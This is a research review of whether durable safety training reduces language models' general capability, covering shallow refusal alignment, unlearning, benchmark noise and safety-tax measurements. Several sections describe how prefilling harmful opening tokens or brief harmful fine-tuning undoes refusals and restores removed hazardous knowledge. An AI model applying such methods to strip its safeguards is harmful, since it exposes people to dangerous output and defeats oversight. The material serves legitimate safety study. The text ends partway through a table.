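# Does deep safety training reduce a language model's general capability?

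## What is deep safety training, and why might it cost capability?

Deep safety training is safety training meant to change a language model's internal representations in a way that later training does not easily undo. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Safety training steers the model away from harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon. Ordinary safety training changes the network only slightly, and a short run of further training can reverse it, so researchers have looked for methods that change the network more deeply. The worry is that these methods might reduce the model's general capability, which includes knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. The capability a model loses because of safety training, relative to a matched model without it, is called the alignment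 tax or safety tax.

### Training stages, representations and refusal

Developers usually train a model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus of text by adjusting its parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output. Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, continues this for a shorter time on higher-quality text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and human judgments of which answers are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining.

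Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a much smaller dataset, usually with far smaller adjustments per step than in pretraining. Safety post-training is one kind of fine-tuning. Companies also fine-tune models to adapt them to their own documents, and attackers do it to remove the effects of safety training. Durability is how much of a safety effect survives later fine-tuning, whether harmless or hostile.

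A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the tokens into long lists of numbers called internal representations. Researchers can test what these representations contain with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given fact from the numbers at one layer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, whether or not the model's output reflects it.

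The most familiar result of safety training is refusal, and refusals tend to begin with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter assistant from Meta, began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

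A model that stops doing something after fine-tuning may have lost the ability, or may still have it but no longer use it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tried to distinguish these cases in models small enough to inspect. They mainly studied small transformers (the standard language-model architecture) trained on artificial strings to count how often a given letter occurs. They also studied transformers into which a tool called Tracr had compiled a known program.

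In the most informative version, nearly all the counting examples in pretraining used the letter *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, on strings built so that *b* usually occurred exactly once more than *a*. The model could either learn to count *b* or keep counting *a* and add one.

The evidence pointed to the second. A probe could still read the count of *a* from the intermediate layers. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the old ability came back and the new one got worse. They called the small addition a "wrapper" over an intact capability. When they retrained the model on its original task, it recovered perfect accuracy in about 3,000 iterations, or in 100 to 1,000 where pretraining had included more practice with *b*. A comparison model that had first learned to count *b* needed 4,500 iterations and a larger learning rate (the size of each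 parameter adjustment) to learn to count *a*. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is not enormous, and the probe and neuron-deletion results are at least as important as evidence for the wrapper.

A second experiment used text closer to ordinary language. Jain and colleagues took small models that write children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop producing plot twists. Under one protocol, twists fell to 12% of stories, the same rate as in a control model pretrained without any twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 iterations, the fine-tuned model produced them in 56% of stories and the control in 31%, which suggests that fine-tuning had not fully removed the ability.

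Fine-tuning did not always produce a wrapper, even in these experiments. With a larger learning rate, the probes sometimes recovered less, and in some Tracr models the computation changed. The wrapper finding applies to gentle fine-tuning of small models.

Later work has supported the central observation and narrowed its implications. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that models trained to forget a chosen subject, a process called unlearning, relearned it quickly. A randomly initialised network trained to imitate the unlearned model behaved the same way but relearned the subject substantially more slowly, which suggests that the original weights had kept information about it that did not appear in the outputs.

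The superficial alignment hypothesis is the broader idea that models acquire almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches them a format for using these. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects evidence in its favour, including the finding that about a thousand examples can be enough to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of this disagreement to loose definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the picture of alignment as a detachable filter, because fine-tuning updates the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning may still make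 only a small, easily reversed change, even if that change isn't in a separate part of the network.

### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found a more specific way in which refusal training is shallow. They first tested base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once it has started, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the opening words more likely.

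To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, they compared each safety-trained model with its base version at every position in a harmful answer. They measured the KL divergence, which is how much the two models' output probabilities differ. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. In the extreme case, safety training would lower the probability of the first harmful token to zero and change nothing after it. The whole harmful answer would then have zero probability, but if someone forced that first token, the model would continue exactly as the base model would.

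Llama-2-7B-Chat was not that extreme, but it was close enough to be fragile. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already written for it, its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model complies with) was 42.1%. Fine-tuning also undid its refusals. Six update steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the opening tokens.

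Safety training mostly changes the start of an answer, partly because of the training data. People do not naturally write answers that begin giving bomb-making instructions and then break off to refuse, and a model that has learned to refuse at once seldom produces such answers for RLHF to penalise. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the training signal also weakens after the opening tokens. If the base model, once a refusal has begun, already gives the next token of that refusal a probability above 1 − ε, training has little left to correct at that position. They prove that the gradient of the model's output probabilities there, which governs how far an update moves the parameters, is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the parameters affect the network's raw scores. A smaller ε therefore means a smaller update,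 and most of the learning happens at the start of the answer. The proof covers only the beginning of fine-tuning, and real models meet its assumption loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening tokens, but only to around 0.5, which is high for open-ended text but far from certainty.

The finding has held up as a description of standard methods. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow alignment as the known condition of current models. However, how shallow the alignment is depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training schedule with a standard preference-training method on three models. The staged version suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) accept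 the early-token result for the models and attacks that Qi and colleagues tested, but not the broader claims that all aligned models share this structure or that post-training changes only style.

### Three meanings of "deep"

Qi and colleagues used "deep" to describe safety that extends further into the response, so that a model can recover from a harmful start. Other researchers use the word for a larger change in internal representations, or for safety that lasts through later training. Papers often switch between these senses, but in experiments the three properties don't always occur together.

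Safety training that reaches further into a response does not necessarily survive later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. When the response was started with five harmful tokens, attack success fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model also held up better under harmless fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break it. A safety effect can also last without reaching any further. In another experiment, they left the original model unchanged and restricted how far later fine-tuning could move its first five output tokens. After training on harmful examples, attack success was 4.6%, against 88.9% without the restriction. (*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes a similar constraint on a small set of safety-related tokens.) Such a restriction protects a company that offers fine-tuning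 as a service and controls the procedure, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without it.

A large internal change can also be short-lived. Circuit breaking pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their 6.9-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) reports a similar result for RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU cut accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions by about half, and a modest amount of retraining restored 27 percentage points. For some other methods in the comparison, retraining restored at most about one point, but this isn't good evidence of durability because those methods had wrecked the model's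 general ability, leaving little to recover.

How far the weights move is also a poor guide. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) examined unlearned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Overall weight movement correlated only weakly with resistance to relearning (a rank correlation of −0.36 with the amount regained, or −0.10 when models made with the paper's own method were excluded). A measure of *which* weights had moved correlated much more strongly, at −0.78 and −0.74 respectively.

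A model's internal representations and its output can also be inconsistent within a single answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a probe of the model's internal state could detect harmful text more clearly the deeper the model was into a harmful response, provided the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Refusal training had little effect on what the model wrote at that depth, even though the information was available.

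### Removing a capability and changing a disposition

Safety training can aim to take an ability away, or to change what a model does with an ability it keeps.

In *Deep Ignorance*, an example of removal, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training corpus so that the model never learned it. The filtered models scored at chance on proxy questions for this knowledge, in a format without answer options. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, though they could still use a relevant passage when someone supplied it. Filtering achieved this durability without changing an existing model's representations.

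Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals are an example of a changed disposition. The model declines to explain how to break into a house, but in the prefilling experiments it readily returns to harmful answers when its opening words are changed.

Which losses count as side effects depends on the goal of the training. If developers want to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, a lower score on that subject is intended, and only the loss of other knowledge, such as ordinary virology, is a side effect. If they only want the model to refuse hazardous requests, any lost knowledge is a side effect.

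### Why expect a cost, and why doubt it

If the wrapper account is right, ordinary safety training does little harm to general capability and is easy to undo because it leaves the underlying capabilities alone. Training that must survive an attack has to change those capabilities, in a network whose parts serve many purposes at once. Chen and colleagues note that nearly every weight matters somewhat both for the knowledge they want to remove and for the knowledge they want to keep. When they applied their pruning method to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 58.3% to 42.9% and stayed down after retraining on harmless data. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU lowered the same model's MMLU accuracy by only 0.6 points, but retraining restored most of the knowledge it had removed.

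Training tokens are also limited, so safety text takes the place of text about other subjects unless the developer pays for a longer run. Filtering leaves less text to train on. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, and O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total number of tokens constant.

However, a large network may be able to store a new disposition in capacity that other tasks hardly use, so a lasting change need not displace anything. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated capabilities from filtering. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to work through safety questions before answering, reports a large change in output probabilities throughout the response on safety data, but very little change on general data. This is consistent with spare capacity, although similar output probabilities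 are only indirect evidence of preserved skill. The small number of neurons in the counting experiment also fits this explanation. But adding one to a count takes very little capacity, and a disposition that has to hold across every subject and survive hostile fine-tuning may need far more.

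## How is the capability cost measured, and what makes a comparison fair?

The usual measure of the alignment tax is a subtraction. Researchers test a model before safety training, test it again afterwards on the same tasks, and report the difference. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

tax = Φ(θ_before, D) − Φ(θ_after, D)

where D is a fixed test suite, θ stands for the model's parameters and Φ is the score. A positive number means that the model has lost capability.

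The measured loss in capability depends heavily on the benchmark. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, it lost 1.5 points on MMLU but 7.0 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. A combined score can hide such losses. Sun and colleagues' summary measure, which combines relative gains in safety with gains and losses elsewhere, rose by 33.9% for this model even though none of its six scores outside safety improved. They advise readers to look at the individual scores as well.

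The result also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The paper's formula uses the pretrained model, but its experiments use one that has already had instruction training. Instruction training raises many test scores, so comparing against the pretrained model could hide a real loss from the safety stage. For methods that act during pretraining, no earlier model can serve as the baseline, so researchers have to train a second model without the safety measure. Any accidental difference between the two models is then included in the measured capability loss.

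### Four kinds of cost

Most people who worry that safety training reduces capability are thinking of a loss of general knowledge or skill. For example, a model that learns to refuse questions about weapons might also get worse at algebra.

Loss of knowledge close to the forget domain (the subject a method tries to remove) needs its own test. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. Their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. On those subjects, the filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 67% less compute, but on history, culture and geography it did slightly better than the unfiltered model. A broad exam would average these results and might show very little. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data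 filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted to remove medical knowledge, so they scored MMLU separately on medicine (six subjects, including anatomy and virology), biology, other sciences and the remaining subjects.

Over-refusal means that a model declines harmless requests it could answer, which makes it less useful even though it has lost no knowledge. Multiple-choice tests often miss this because the usual scoring method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, leaving no room for a refusal. When the model writes its own answer, a refusal normally counts as a mistake and looks like a lack of knowledge.

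The remaining thing to measure is extra compute, because a method can show no tax in the formula when the developer has used more training time to avoid it. Plain safety fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took Sun and colleagues 1 hour 49 minutes. Their own method, which removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with general skills, took 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general training data took 4 hours 5 minutes.

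### The recurring tests

Four tests come up repeatedly in this literature.

| Test | Contents | Size | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each | 14,042 questions | 25% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems that need several steps and a written answer | 1,319 problems | About 0% |
| WMDP | Questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, with four options each | 3,668 questions | 25% |
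| XSTest | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, plus truly harmful ones for contrast | 250 harmless, 200 harmful | None (the score is a refusal rate) |

A lower WMDP score is a capability loss only when developers meant to change the model's disposition rather than remove its knowledge. XSTest scores also need careful interpretation, because the test includes both harmless and harmful prompts. A model is over-refusing if it refuses the harmless ones, which are typically questions like how to kill a Python process. But a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful ones. Sun and colleagues report refusals only on the harmful prompts, so their XSTest figures don't measure over-refusal.

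### Floor and ceiling effects

A benchmark can't measure how much capability safety training removes if the model already scored at chance. If a small model gets 25% on MMLU, which is chance on four-option questions, both before and after safety training, the measured loss is zero even if the model knows less than it did.

This can affect fairly large models. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged 25.9% on MMLU and 4.1% on GSM8K. The MMLU score came from the standard format, in which the prompt lists all four options and the model answers with a letter. The average rose to 37.5% in the cloze format, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer, so the models had learned some of the MMLU material. Strong models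 do better in the standard format. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.7% in the standard format and 60.6% in the cloze format.

Rathi and Radford found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for exam questions to show whether filtering had any effect. Shilov and colleagues, whose largest model had 254 million parameters, didn't use WMDP for the same reason.

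When a model's score is already near zero, a large relative loss can look small in points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the safety-trained Qwen model fell from 3.33% to 0.79%, a loss of only 2.5 points but about three-quarters of its correct answers. At the high end of the scale, small differences between strong models are hard to interpret when a benchmark is highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores have bunched together. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks highly saturated.

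### Sampling noise

Suppose a model solves 35% of the problems in GSM8K. A different but equally good set of 1,319 problems would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this fluctuation, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions:

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,319) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points.

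The difference between two scores contains the noise of both. If each score has a standard error of 1.3 points and the measurements are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.3² + 1.3²), or about 1.84 points. By the usual 95% convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.6 points here. A fall from 35% to 32% is smaller than that, so it could be chance.

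Researchers can detect smaller differences by giving both models the same problems and comparing the results problem by problem, because models tend to fail on the same problems. If r is the correlation between the two models' results, the standard error of the difference becomes 1.3 × √(2 − 2r) points. With r = 0.5, that is again 1.3 points, and the threshold falls to about 2.6 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found the same rule of thumb, that a paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score.

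Averaging several answers to each question reduces noise further, since a model often gives different answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Without averaging, scores on very small tests are much noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for the same model on the same questions. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

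A claim of "no significant loss" is weak evidence of no loss if it rests on two single GSM8K scores, because that comparison has little chance of detecting a 2-point drop. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reported error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

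### Variation between training runs

The calculation above leaves out variation from training. If a developer trains the same model twice with different random seeds, the two copies will score differently. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.41 points on GSM8K and 0.57 on MMLU. This variation is about as large as one standard error on GSM8K (0.44 points) and larger than one on MMLU (0.37 points). The paper describes it as generally well below the 95% confidence interval, but that interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. The GSM8K standard deviation comes from models with about 4% accuracy, and it could be quite different at 35%.

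*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the random seed, and found variation between runs roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually report. If a study trains only one safety-trained model and one control, a measured capability loss of a point or two could be due to chance, and so could a finding of no loss.

### Effective compute

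Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring loss instead of accuracy. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over a body of text. It changes smoothly, so it can show a decline even in a model that is still guessing on exams. But few people can judge whether a rise from 3.00 to 3.03 is serious.

Effective compute turns the loss into a more familiar quantity: the training compute that an unmodified model would need to reach the same loss. The conversion relies on a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found across many model sizes. When developers choose the model size well for their budget, loss L falls as a power of compute C:

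L ∝ C^(−0.05)

A 1% higher loss can be expressed as the extra compute needed to make up for it. Loss varies as compute to the power −0.05, so compute varies as loss to the power −20. Lowering the loss by a factor of 1.01 therefore takes 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22 times as much compute, or 22% more. Equivalently, the unmodified model could have reached the worse loss with about 18% less compute. Few benchmarks would detect a 1% change in loss, but a developer would notice having to spend 22% more on a large training run.

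The exact percentage depends on the fitted curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) obtained an exponent of 0.044 from a plain power law, which would change the 22% to 25%. The exponent rose to 0.065 when the fit included an irreducible loss of 0.99, the part that no model can eliminate because text is never fully predictable. The power law then applies only to the loss above 0.99. If the total loss is 3, a 1% increase raises the part above 0.99 by 1.5%, which gives 26%, close to the 25% from the plain power law. Applying 0.065 to the whole loss would wrongly give 17%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the irreducible loss can make the exponent too small by more than a factor of two, so the exponent and the irreducible loss have to come from the same fit.

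Researchers can measure how loss changes with compute in their own models instead of borrowing an exponent. Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes, plotted their loss against compute, and used the curve to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model needed to match each filtered one. They did this mainly to show how thoroughly token filtering removes medical knowledge, but the same method can measure unwanted losses of capability. Shilov and colleagues fitted separate curves for biology, neighbouring subjects and general knowledge, which gave them the 67% figure.

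Effective compute is best suited to methods that act during pretraining. After post-training, a model may predict ordinary web text less well simply because it now writes like an assistant, and converting that change into compute would exaggerate the damage to its capability. Effective compute also can't measure over-refusal.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

To attribute a difference in capability to safety training, researchers need two models that match in number of training tokens, data quality, post-training and prompt format, and in how any text removed from the training data was replaced.

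The number of training tokens matters even in short fine-tuning runs, because further training on almost anything can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier. A good control is therefore a model fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless text. Sun and colleagues did not match token counts when they compared ways to protect capability. The version with general data processed 25.2 million input tokens, while their own method processed 4.4 million.

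Data quality can bias the result in the other direction. If a strong model rewrites harmful documents into clear, careful prose, a model trained on the new text may improve because the writing is better, and this gain could hide a real loss of capability. The control model should be trained on rewritten text of similar quality without the safety content. Comparisons involving SafeLM, a model with safety signals in its pretraining data, need to be checked for this bias.

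Both models also need the same post-training and prompt format, or the test may measure familiarity with exams. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models once on 122,000 multiple-choice examples, and accuracy on similar unseen questions rose from 23% to 66%. If one model had more practice with the format, the effect on its score could be much larger than any plausible loss of capability from safety training.

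When a filter removes training text, the fair comparison depends on whether the developer has other text to replace it. Shilov and colleagues kept the number of training steps constant, so their filtered models saw more text on other subjects in place of biology. On general knowledge, these models matched unfiltered models trained with 10% more compute under the weak filter, which removed only biology, and 15% more under the strict one. This benefits a developer with a fixed compute budget and plenty of spare text, but it isn't evidence that knowing biology makes a model worse at history. A developer who has already used all the good text available would have to repeat documents or train on less. The fair control for that developer is an unfiltered model trained on the whole of the same limited collection.

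## What does ordinary safety post-training cost, and what causes the loss?

Ordinary safety post-training can leave a model's general capability almost unchanged, or it can cut accuracy on hard problems by more than half. Much of the difference comes from who wrote the training examples and how the model learns from them. Deep methods should be compared with the ordinary methods that reduce capability least, since a developer who wanted only shallow safety could choose one of those.

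The first measurements came from general-purpose assistants. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues discussed the "alignment tax", the capability lost by aligning a model. They found that mild interventions, such as a long prompt showing a helpful and honest assistant, did not make large models less capable. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 with RLHF to make OpenAI's InstructGPT, it got worse at reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and translation from French, although mixing pretraining text back into the training reduced the damage. Most of that training taught the model to follow instructions, so the losses didn't come from safety training alone. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then compared models of up to 52 billion parameters. After RLHF, small models did worse on a wide range of tests.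 Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well when it did. This suggested that the loss might disappear as models grew.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, reopened the question of how much safety training reduces capability. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that developers build these models from earlier chat models and keep much the same structure. The reasoning ability comes from an extra round of training, and later safety training can damage it.

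Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested this on three public 32-billion-parameter reasoning models derived from the same Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned each for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" The other is a sample from SafeChain, in which another model reasons about the request at length before responding. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 unseen harmful prompts that drew an answer an automatic classifier judged harmful.

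Huang and colleagues averaged the accuracy of their main model, s1.1-32B, across two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH500, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. The average fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after DirectRefusal and to 56.3% after SafeChain. The original Qwen model averaged 40.8% before reasoning training, so about ten minutes of DirectRefusal training on eight GPUs removed more than the whole gain from reasoning training. The GPQA results for all three models were as follows.

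| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful score before | Harmful score after DirectRefusal | Harmful score after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Huang and colleagues describe this as a seemingly unavoidable trade-off between reasoning and safety when one stage of training follows the other. The LIMO result doesn't fit that description very well, because SafeChain training lowered the model's GPQA score by 8 points without making it safer. At the other extreme, the DeepSeek model lost only one point (two questions out of 198) after SafeChain training, but its harmful score fell only modestly.

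The experiment also lacks a control model fine-tuned on the same number of harmless questions with equally short reasoning, so it's hard to tell how much of the loss came from learning to refuse and how much from training on one-sentence reasoning 5,000 times. DirectRefusal contains no harmless questions, so nothing in the training taught the model when not to refuse.

All of this training was supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning would reduce capability as much. *SAVeR²* uses reinforcement learning. After a short supervised warm-up, it selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for responses that pass automatic checks.

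### Safety answers written by another model

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the loss of capability to the source of the training text. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example. If another model or a person wrote the example, it contains many tokens that the model would rarely have chosen, and these tokens change the model most. As a result, the model learns someone else's way of reasoning along with the refusals.

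Their remedy is to have the model rewrite the safety data in its own words, rephrasing each piece of reasoning and each answer separately. A filter then replaces rewrites that are too long, or that comment on the task instead of doing it, with the original text. The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on the original and rewritten versions of three datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

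| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Share of the loss recovered | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting helped every time, but by widely varying amounts, and even the best result was 9 points below the starting model. Part of the remaining loss may come from the rewriting, because a model paraphrasing someone else's argument still follows an argument it might never have produced unprompted.

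Some of the measured loss in reasoning is likely to be over-refusal, or a habit of cutting the reasoning short, rather than lost ability. After training on the original R1-ACT data, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its questions have up to ten options, so guessing gives roughly 10%. A model that had only forgotten the material should still have reached that rate, so s1.1-7B was probably failing to give usable answers. Xie and colleagues also found that the DirectRefusal model complied with only 49.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, down from 100%, and often repeated stock phrases from its training data. They say this repetition is also why its answers to mathematics problems shared so little wording with the original model's.

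In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and raised the rewritten share from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers on MATH500 became more similar to those of the original model. The researchers present the correlation between similarity and accuracy as support for their explanation, but some correlation is inevitable because a refusal in place of a solution is both wrong and unlike the original answer. The rise in accuracy after rewriting is stronger evidence because it followed a deliberate change to the text.

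The remedy also worked on s1.1-32B. Its reasoning average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal text, but only to 60.1% with the rewritten text. The safety average was 97.0% with the original text and 93.9% with the rewritten text. This experiment nearly repeated the one in *Safety Tax*, using the same model, dataset, learning rate and number of passes. After training on the original text, the GPQA scores in the two experiments were almost identical, at about 35.4%, but the MATH500 score was 74.4% in this experiment and 48.8% in *Safety Tax*. Sampling noise on 500 problems can't explain a difference of 26 points, so some detail of the training or testing must have a large effect.

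The most encouraging result came from a much smaller update using QLoRA, which freezes a compressed copy of the model and trains only small added matrices. After this training on the rewritten data, s1.1-7B responded safely 98.7% of the time, and its reasoning average was 59.2%, slightly above where it started. The corresponding run on the original text left the safety scores unchanged, so it apparently taught the model nothing and doesn't help isolate the effect of rewriting. Still, the successful run suggests that a large change in disposition need not measurably reduce capability.

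Rewriting training data in the model's own words doesn't protect capability in every kind of fine-tuning. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught models new facts from documents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 85.3% to 68.1% after training on invented news stories, and to 65.0% after training on its own paraphrases of them instead. This is likely because a model gives a low probability to a fact that contradicts its earlier training, however the fact is worded, whereas most chat models can already refuse requests.

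### Training on the model's own responses

Even when a model writes its own training examples, they stay fixed while the model changes, so it keeps imitating text it wrote earlier under different instructions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that this is a second source of the capability loss, because supervised fine-tuning weights every token in an example equally, even though only a few determine whether the model refuses.

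To find those tokens, they compared Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, with a copy of itself given a safety instruction, using 500 harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two was highest in the first 10 tokens of the response and had decayed after about 30. It was also high on particular tokens, including openers such as "Sure" and "Here". After supervised fine-tuning on refusals it had written itself, the model still diverged substantially from the safety-instructed copy. Fu and colleagues conclude that the training signal spreads over the whole response, so it corrects too little where the model decides how to respond and disturbs general reasoning elsewhere.

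They infer this from output probabilities on one very small model, and the main experiment doesn't measure gradients directly. This inference also needs to be reconciled with Lyu and colleagues' finding that the gradient shrinks where the next token is already highly probable. The tokens in a stock refusal may be that predictable, but a long chain of reasoning contains many less predictable tokens, and each can contribute to the update.

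Their method, OPSA, works in four steps:

1. The model in training writes its own response to a prompt, without any special instruction.
2. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same prompt plus an instruction. For a harmful prompt the instruction encourages refusal, and for a harmless one it encourages help.
3. At each token of the response, the frozen copy gives its probabilities for what should come next.
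4. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the frozen copy.

Where the model and its frozen copy already agree, the update is close to zero. The training is on-policy because the current model generates the text. The method works only if the instruction changes the frozen copy's behaviour, so the researchers tried 30 candidate instructions and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe response into a safe one.

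The table compares OPSA with SafeChain, whose text comes from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and with ThinkSafe, which uses supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered responses. It gives average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science and coding.

| Model | Before safety training | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7% | 39.1% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
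| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
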